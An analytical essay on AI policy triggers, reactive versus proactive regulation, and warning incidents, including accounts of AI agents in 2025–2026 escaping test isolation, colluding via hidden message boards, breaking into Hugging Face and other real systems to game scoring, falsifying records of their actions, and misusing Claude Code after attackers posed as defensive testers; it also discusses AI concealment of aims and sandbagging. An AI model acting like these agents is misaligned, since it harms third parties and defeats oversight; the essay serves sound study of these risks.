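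Critics often answer that developers first learn a great deal from weaker AI systems. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI*, agrees but denies that this is enough. His main comparison is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 using the lessons of the First World War. French planners left gaps where they thought an invasion would be slow. They expected German troops to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give France time to move its army into position. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell. The French could have recovered from many smaller mistakes in the war, but they could not go back to 1929 and build the line again. Yudkowsky therefore uses "one try" to describe the whole undertaking, which may contain many smaller tries.

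The classic defence of learning from mistakes comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, against requiring people to guarantee that nothing will go wrong before they try something new. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. In his view, a technology becomes safe because people find and fix the faults in its early versions, so permitting fewer trials leaves more faults hidden. He distinguished anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, from resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, and he thought modern societies had come to rely too heavily on anticipation.

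Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because they have different sizes of error in mind. Wildavsky later based his case partly on a "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays safe as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's work, Short (1990) points out that this rule holds only on the condition that one part can fail without bringing down the others, since otherwise backups don't protect the system. In large systems whose parts depend closely on each other, failures spread, and if an error destroys the whole system, nobody is left to learn from it.

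Wildavsky recognised this type of case. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society in which the slightest error might spread and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They were describing how things look to a society that has lost confidence in itself, and did not say that the United States was in that position. A follower of Wildavsky today could accept Bostrom's principle and still argue that people class far too many dangers as unrecoverable.

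That complaint is partly right about AI policy. Bostrom's category is very narrow. He calls both a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from either. By that standard, almost every harm that AI laws define as catastrophic is endurable, including one that meets California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would leave many governments able to learn from it. Premise 2 would still be true in a weaker sense, since nobody could bring back the dead or adequately compensate their families. But the argument for acting early would then depend on the size of the loss rather than the impossibility of a second attempt.

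### How often smaller harms come first

If catastrophes usually follow smaller harms of the same kind, a government can wait for the smaller harms and respond to those. Bostrom acknowledges that some existential risks have milder versions. Small meteors hit the Earth more often than large ones, and scientists can use the small impacts to estimate how likely a large one is. He adds that most of the serious risks have no such precedent. But a lack of precedent doesn't show that the first event of a new kind will be large.

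A simple model helps separate the two claims. Suppose a certain kind of harmful event always kills at least 10 people, and the chance of an event killing x people or more is (x/10)^-a. A lower exponent a makes very large events more common, which statisticians call a heavier tail. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has enough data to estimate a for AI.

With a = 0.5, the chance that an event kills 1,000 people or more is 100^-0.5, or one in ten. On average, nine smaller events come before the first one of that size. About seven of them kill fewer than 100 people and about two kill between 100 and 999. With a = 1, only one event in a hundred is that large, and an average of 99 smaller ones come first. Even more smaller events come before larger catastrophes on average, because the chance that an event kills a million people or more is about one in 316 with a = 0.5 and one in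 100,000 with a = 1.

These are averages, and society could be unlucky. With a = 0.5, the first event has a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people or more, and there is a 27 percent chance that fewer than three smaller events come before one of that size. Because the distribution has a heavy tail, most of the expected deaths also come from rare, enormous events. At the same a, half of all events kill fewer than 40 people, but if the only upper limit is a world population of 8 billion, the average event kills about 566,000. This average is a reason to care a great deal about large events, but it doesn't change the order in which events arrive.

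Heavy tails alone therefore do not make the first event catastrophic. Premise 3 also requires either that something removes the small events or that society responds so slowly that a large event happens before its response to the small ones takes effect.

### When the response is slower than the events

Suppose a government needs three years after the first event to put safeguards in place, and more events occur at regular intervals during that time. The table shows the chance that at least one of these events, including the first, kills 1,000 or more people.

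| | One event a year | One event a month |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 34% | 98% |
| a = 1 | 4% | 31% |

The frequency of events matters as much as their size distribution. With one event a month, the chance of a large event before the safeguards are in place is nearly one in three even with the thinner tail, and the government would have seen dozens of smaller events by then. The model also keeps the distribution fixed. If AI systems became more capable during those three years, later events would probably be worse than early ones, and delay would be riskier.

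This version of premise 3 assumes the least about AI, because slow government is a familiar problem. Karnofsky (2024) observes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that other industries took decades to develop mature, widely used ways of managing risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried about catastrophe, accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In 2025, however, they had seen no examples of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

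However, a slow response does not by itself require a proactive trigger. A government could write the safeguards in advance, build the capacity to enforce them, and still wait for a first harm before putting them into effect. If that cut the response time from three years to a few weeks, the chance of a large event in the first line of the table would drop from 34 percent to about 10 percent, which is the chance that the first event is large. For many dangers that would be a great improvement. To show that even a fast reactive rule would come too late, an advocate of proactive triggers has to explain why the small cases might never happen.

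### Mechanisms that could remove the small cases

If a sudden jump in capability let AI systems help with small attacks and enormous ones at nearly the same time, attackers would have little chance to carry out the small ones first. The expected number of small attacks in the gap between the two abilities is the rate at which they occur multiplied by the length of the gap. If small attacks happen at random about twice a year, a six-month gap would produce one on average, with a 37 percent chance of none. A three-year gap would produce six on average, with about a 1 in 400 chance of none.

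So the jump need not be instantaneous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop within two to ten years. The growth curves in the group's model are smooth, but "they just grow very very fast". Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Ardennes, where German battalions crossed the border in a continuous process, one after another, and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences between the first battalion and the next.

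Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI research. They argue that most benefits and risks come from using AI, and that its use spreads slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals took years to adopt special-purpose prediction tools, but the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided to adopt it. AI companies also face few barriers to using their own newest models in their research.

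The argument about slow adoption is convincing for accidents in hospitals or banks, where an organisation has to decide to rely on an AI system, but much weaker for deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

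Whether capabilities will jump remains unsettled. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published by *Asterisk* in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI", a much more general and powerful kind of AI than existed at the time, but disagreed about what happens after that. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which it is too late. A comment on the same review defends the book, arguing that even if progress is continuous, people must still apply lessons from observable failures to a situation in which "failure kills the observer". This reply shows that continuous progress is compatible with disaster, but it doesn't show that the dangerous period will be too short for smaller failures to occur, which premise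 3 requires.

Dangerous capabilities can also become widely available suddenly, without any advance in the capabilities themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor include the release of an open-weight model and the theft of a company's weights among the shocks that a society should prepare for. Either could give many people a dangerous ability within days. Such a jump in availability is easier to foresee than a research breakthrough, and developers partly control it because they choose what to release and how well to guard the weights.

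Concealment would remove the small harms more thoroughly. An AI system with aims its developers would not accept might behave well while they could still correct it, and act on those aims only when it expected to succeed. If the system was avoiding small harms for this reason, a long record of good behaviour would be very little evidence of its aims. Yudkowsky compares this to trusting somebody with a billion dollars because they were honest with ten. A person willing to steal the billion might have left the ten dollars alone because it was not worth the trouble.

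Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine the inside of a model in a way that nobody can examine a human suspect. They can also use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and they already test for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that researchers have observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models. This makes the danger less hypothetical, but it also shows that some deceptive systems get caught, and a system that is still bad at deceiving people is likely to be caught early.

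Concealment would remove every small case only if AI systems became good at hiding their aims before any of them acted on those aims carelessly. A single system that acted too early could reveal the problem in all the others. Concealment could still succeed if developers train away every deception they detect, because the deceptions that remain may be the ones they cannot detect. Concealment is the most powerful of these mechanisms but also the most speculative, since nobody has shown that training will have this effect.

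If many people misused AI at once, there would still be small cases, but they would happen together, so nobody could learn from one in time to prevent the next. In the model above with a = 0.5, thirty simultaneous attacks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that killed 1,000 people or more. The combined damage could also be catastrophic even if every attack was small.

This could happen if a widely used model became available with a dangerous ability, or if a method of evading its safeguards spread online. It is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological ones, because an attacker can run malicious software as soon as it is ready and many targets share the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers depended on one company's software. They also point out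 that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Different groups would take different amounts of time to get these, and some would probably fail or get caught first, which would warn the authorities.

Past cyberattacks also show why the type of harm matters. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly but completely upset. Software companies then improved their browsers, operating systems and patching, and paid people to report flaws. Society could withstand that period because most losses were financial. A similar period with engineered viruses might itself be catastrophic.

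### Signs that appear before the harm

The best argument for premise 4 is that an ability normally exists before anyone uses it to do harm. A developer has a new model before the public does and can test it. Karnofsky warns that it may be impossible to get solid, quantified answers about the risk of AI-assisted weapons until some AI systems clearly pose it, and by then the danger may already be significant. But there may still be some time between the first dangerous system and the first attack, and a proactive trigger is designed to use that time. Whether there are warning signs at all is a separate question from how well current tests can detect them.

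Wildavsky doubted that people could foresee dangers well enough. He argued that anticipation has to rest on experience or theory, so if experience is too dangerous to permit, only theory is left, and the harms people can imagine are endless compared with those that have happened. He developed these ideas in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But according to Short's summary of the book, he preferred anticipation only where people could predict the change well and knew what to do about it. With just one of the two, he thought prevention would probably do more harm than good. Katzman (1988), reviewing the book, agreed that anticipation is difficult or even impossible for unfamiliar technologies.

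Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion about AI. They adopt Marchant and Stevens's earlier view that rules based on predicting harm suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to determine before people use it. Bostrom would concede part of this, since his list of catastrophes includes an entry for "something unforeseen" on the grounds that it would be foolish to think anyone had already imagined every serious risk. A proactive trigger covers only dangers that somebody has thought of and found a way to measure.

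Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, and it is awkward for supporters of proactive triggers because he accepts their first three premises. He cites the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics very well, but tests on the ground would not have reproduced those exact conditions. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well. He adds that any test people can safely run involves an AI system that cannot kill them, so it differs from the situation they care about in the most important respect.

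Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. The more completely an AI system hides its aims, the less likely it is to cause small harms first, but the less likely it also is to reveal those aims in a test. Someone who relies on concealment to defend premise 3 may therefore have to give up premise 4. Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. In *Time*, he called for shutting down the development of such systems rather than for better triggers.

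Triggers based on capability avoid part of this problem, because a developer can measure what a model can do without knowing its goals. They work best for dangers that tests can detect but that would arrive suddenly, without smaller harms first. Help with biological weapons may well fit that description, since an uplift trial could find that a model makes novices much more capable even if no terrorist had yet tried to use one. A takeover by an AI system that deliberately underperformed in its tests would not fit it.

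### The price of acting early

Premise 5 requires more than a large possible loss. A 1 percent chance of preventing an enormous catastrophe can justify a great deal of spending, but the calculation also has to include the chance that the precaution fails, the benefits that people give up and any new dangers it creates. Short quotes Wildavsky's version of this test, that the criterion should be "net benefit", not "no harm". Wildavsky also thought that heavy precaution could make catastrophes worse. He argued that if only large organisations can afford to meet the rules, society ends up with fewer approaches and a more uniform response, and it will have spent the resources it needs when something unexpected happens.

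Kapoor and Narayanan raise the same worry about AI. In their 2026 essay, they call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Many proactive triggers do at least the first two. They cite encryption software as one historical warning. The US government once treated it as a threat to law enforcement, imposed export controls, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

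They also doubt that restrictions on AI would delay harm for long. When they wrote, openly available models were only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to contain a dangerous ability would have to control more and more of what people could publish. They propose building resilience instead. For biological attacks, this includes better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it means using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, and they do not depend on every developer obeying the same rule.

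This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a weaker one against proactive triggers. Resilience also has to be in place before the attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested too little in it and is not known for doing such work well. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A trigger that delays a release for three months would be nearly useless if everybody just waited, but it could be valuable if power companies and hospitals spent those months fixing their systems. Early-warning systems are also on their list of measures that would help however AI develops.

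Short, too, thinks Wildavsky gave anticipation too little credit. He argues that many hazards come to light because scientists look for them, and that public health improved at least partly because governments monitored it more actively than Wildavsky's preferences would seem to allow. He also raises the question of fairness, since the benefits of unrestricted trial and error may be spread across a whole society, but the people who suffer from a particular error have often had no say in the trial.

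The choice of what to try also matters. An article from AEI, an American think tank, applies Wildavsky's principles to AI and concludes that open-source AI should be a cornerstone of any safety strategy, because parts of a system must face risks for the whole to adapt. Widely available models let more people discover faults. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so it cannot end the trial if the release turns out to be a mistake.

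Wildavsky's 1979 letter allows a compromise. A resilient society, he wrote, would guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they occurred. A policy with a few narrow capability thresholds is close to this, much closer than a rule requiring developers to prove every new model harmless. Karnofsky goes further and recommends trial and error for the safeguards themselves. Companies would publish imperfect commitments early, see where they fail in practice and revise them, much as they do with their products. They could then find a badly chosen threshold or an unworkable test without waiting for an attack to expose it. Governments would find this harder, as Karnofsky recognises, because every change to a law means another political battle, and a mistake in an early statute could last for years.

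## Whether smaller incidents give warning in time

People who favour reactive rules rarely want to wait for a catastrophe, because they expect limited harms to come first and governments to act on those. This works only if a limited incident occurs, somebody recognises the larger danger it points to, and companies or governments change their rules before anything worse happens. A warning incident is a near miss or limited harm that reveals the possibility of a much larger harm. AI developers have disclosed several possible warning incidents since late 2025.

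### Break-ins by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of these targets. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each attack. Anthropic itself detected the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. It then expanded its systems for detecting this kind of misuse.

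In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. They were running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents (separate copies of a model, each working on its own task) were supposed to be isolated but found a way to leave messages for each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They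 broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

OpenAI's technical report records that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials, saw a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned a separate break-in on OpenAI's network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two break-ins. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

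That announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was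 real.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The first review also missed a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January. Anthropic found that case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when |
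|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude Code | September 2025 | Anthropic, the same month |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23–24 July |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |

Another case occurred outside the companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model access.

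Small incidents of this type have occurred more than once before any catastrophe. This counts against the view that the first AI system to escape its developer's control will cause a disaster. The table also shows how much the number of known incidents depends on who is looking for them. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, but the company started looking only after OpenAI's announcement in July.

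### Recognising the danger

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to block it. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the run did not have to stop.

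A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI discovered that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service. It fixed the flaws responsible and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers.

Smaller incidents did come first, as supporters of reactive policy hope, and the earliest one anyone noticed came about six weeks before the harm. OpenAI treated the July outage as a security fault and repaired it, but the agents still tended to cooperate without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered, even though colleagues had seen some of it in May. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered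 an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although this estimate comes from a test on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew.

Most of what is known about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the week of the attack. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it notes. METR also discloses that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

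Anthropic recognised its incidents quickly once it had found them, but later changed its mind about what they meant. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging than Anthropic had first suggested, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

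The two explanations call for different responses. Closing the open connection would be enough if that was the only problem, but if the models will reason their way to harmful actions to finish a task, they may do so in other settings. A government that had written rules in the first week of August would have had only the first explanation.

Delays like this can do much more damage when the harm is physical. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In late 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Germany and the obstetrician William McBride in Australia independently linked it to severe birth defects. By then, the usual estimate is that the drug had affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. The defects appeared months after the mothers had taken the drug, and no single doctor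 saw many cases.

Thalidomide had produced a milder warning too. By the end of 1960, doctors had reported nerve damage in adults who had taken it for long periods. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the application to sell the drug. She already considered the safety data inadequate, and when she read about the nerve damage, she asked whether the drug might also harm a foetus. She never approved it. In Germany, where the drug was already on sale, the same reports led to restrictions on sales without a prescription, but many women kept taking it until November 1961.

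Kelsey could act on a weak signal because the law let her withhold approval until the company had shown that the drug was safe. Congress passed that law in 1938, a year after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed about 100 Americans. A reactive trigger produced a preventive rule, which protected most Americans from a different drug more than twenty years later. Some were still exposed, because the manufacturer had given out samples for what it described as clinical trials, and the FDA counted 17 affected births.

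### From an incident to a new rule

AI companies changed their practices within weeks of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in this training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had existed on 27 June, it would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later added tests modelled on the incidents and set stricter requirements for outside testing partners.

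Members of Congress also reacted quickly, but mostly by introducing bills. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a bipartisan group proposed that AI companies maintain a "kill switch". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In early September, lawmakers from both parties also proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). On 1 October, two senators introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

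Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines why some disasters lead to legislation and others don't. It defines a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem, but attention alone doesn't produce a policy. Birkland found that in the United States, Congress talked mostly about relief after hurricanes, while earthquakes prompted more discussion of prevention, largely because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to propose preventive measures.

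The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is one of his examples of an event that did change the law. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker ran aground in Alaska. It passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later.

The US drug law of 1962 followed a similar course. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his reform bill had been badly weakened by the summer of 1962. In July, the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill less than three months later. The law required companies to prove that new drugs were effective, and it no longer let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Reformers already wanted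 the requirement, and they got the votes to pass it because of the scandal.

By these standards, it is too early to call Congress slow on AI, and some of the preparation was already done. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June, nearly a month before OpenAI's announcement. Many AI policy researchers and advocates also have proposals ready. But unlike the oil spill and thalidomide, the Hugging Face attack had no victims the public could see. Its main victim was a technology company that recovered. Some of the pressure on Congress also had other causes. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reporting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September.

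Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in aerosols and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, based on theory and laboratory work. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors and its scientists were still checking them.

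Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet conclusively shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and no one could have counted the resulting skin cancers until long afterward. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the treaty as preventive rather than a response to harmful events. That description is fair if the harm is illness, but less clearly so if it is ozone loss, which had already begun. Historians disagree about how much the news from Antarctica helped bring about the treaty.

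The protocol shows that governments can agree on costly measures while the evidence is incomplete. The parties also agreed to review the science regularly, and in the early 1990s they replaced the cut with a full phase-out. However, the treaty came 13 years after the first warning. The world could tolerate that delay because ozone loss was gradual and, over several decades, reversible. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. A danger from AI that developed over months would need a faster response, even if the early evidence was just as good.

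### Learning from incidents or getting used to them

The 2026 incidents give some support to Wildavsky's faith in trial and error. They did limited damage and taught people things that ordinary testing had not. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Hugging Face learned that model safeguards can hinder defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the company had to use an open-weight Chinese model instead. Disclosure then spread some of these lessons. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and both companies let METR investigate.

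OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". But people act on a warning only if they agree it is serious, and some did not. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the attack. People had a similar argument about nuclear power after Three Mile Island, when opponents saw proof of danger and supporters pointed out that the containment had worked.

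Repetition can make this worse, because small incidents that end safely can reassure people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying the space shuttle after engineers found damage in 1981 to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more like an acceptable part of flying, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue was somewhat similar, since the agents were behaving strangely but had not yet hurt anyone outside the company. Press coverage may also show a hint of fatigue. Muncaster (2026) reported the fourth Claude case under the headline *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

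Even people who take the incidents seriously may draw too much or too little from them. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a test, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what this apparent improvement means for real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the test was a simulation. It also checked its monitors against the original incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, but a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

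The incidents provide even less evidence about a system that hides its aims from people. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents, however, researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software, but a human investigator would have read the same records. The falsification is a useful early sign of a dangerous skill, and also a reason to doubt that later incidents will be as easy to reconstruct. The METR investigators already had to rely heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

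How far a society can rely on smaller incidents for warning therefore depends on the danger. Agents have broken out of tests and into other people's computers in several limited cases, companies have changed their practices, and legislators have specific failures to write rules about. For biological weapons, the closest case in this record is the alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues examined, and nobody confirmed that AI played any part in it. More break-ins by agents would not show whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

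## How early a trigger must fire

OpenAI's security tool raised its alert on 27 June, two weeks before the company's agents reached Hugging Face's servers. Stopping a test run takes minutes, so there was ample time to prevent the attack. If the only adequate response had been to rebuild the company's network defences, which might take a year, the alert would have come too late.

A trigger is early enough if the response time is shorter than the lead time. The lead time runs from when a model reaches the trigger level to when the harm would occur. The response time is how long it takes for somebody to detect that the model has reached the level, for managers or officials to then decide what to do, and for engineers to put the safeguards in place. Detection alone can be slow, since newer models sometimes come out before a biological trial of an older one is finished. If the response takes longer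 than the lead time, the harm occurs before the safeguards are in place, even though everyone has followed the rule.

A developer can gain time in advance by setting the trigger further below the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is the buffer. Once a model reaches the trigger, the developer can do little to gain more time except stop development.

### How large the buffer has to be

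Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every d months and safeguards take R months to prepare. The ability grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) in that time. For the safeguards to be ready when the ability reaches the dangerous level, the trigger has to fire at or below 2^(-R/d) times that level.

If a response takes 12 months and the ability doubles every 4 months, the ability will double three times during the response, so the trigger should be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 2 months, it will double six times, and the trigger should be set at one sixty-fourth. The table gives the highest safe trigger level for several response times, as a share of the dangerous level.

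| Response time | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 71% |
| 6 months | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Faster progress can therefore make a trigger that once fired early enough fire too late, even if no one changes it. Suppose a developer sets its trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level when the doubling time is 4 months, and the doubling time then falls to 2 months. A model now gets from the trigger to the dangerous level in 6 months. The safeguards still take 12 months to prepare, and by then the model has eight times the ability that the developer judged dangerous.

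One rule may also require safeguards that take very different amounts of time to put in place. A company can switch off a product feature within a day but may need years to protect its model weights against a foreign intelligence service. A single trigger for both will be too late for the security work or needlessly early for the feature, so it makes sense to start the security work at a lower threshold.

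A promise to pause makes the condition much easier to meet. If a developer stops training when the trigger fires, its model stops improving, so the buffer has to cover only the time needed to detect the crossing and decide to stop. If that takes a month and the doubling time is 4 months, a trigger at 84 percent of the dangerous level is low enough. But a pause at one company doesn't stop the others, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Without a pause, the buffer has to cover the time the whole response takes.

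The formula treats ability as a quantity with a true zero, like length or computing power, but most test scores do not have one. A model that answers 10 percent of a set of virology questions correctly does not have one eighth of the ability of a model that answers 80 percent. The formula also assumes that harm follows as soon as the ability exists. If ability doubles every 4 months and attackers would need another 6 months to use it, a 12-month response could begin at 35 percent of the dangerous level. A cautious planner would not rely on those 6 months, because nobody knows how quickly the first attacker will move.

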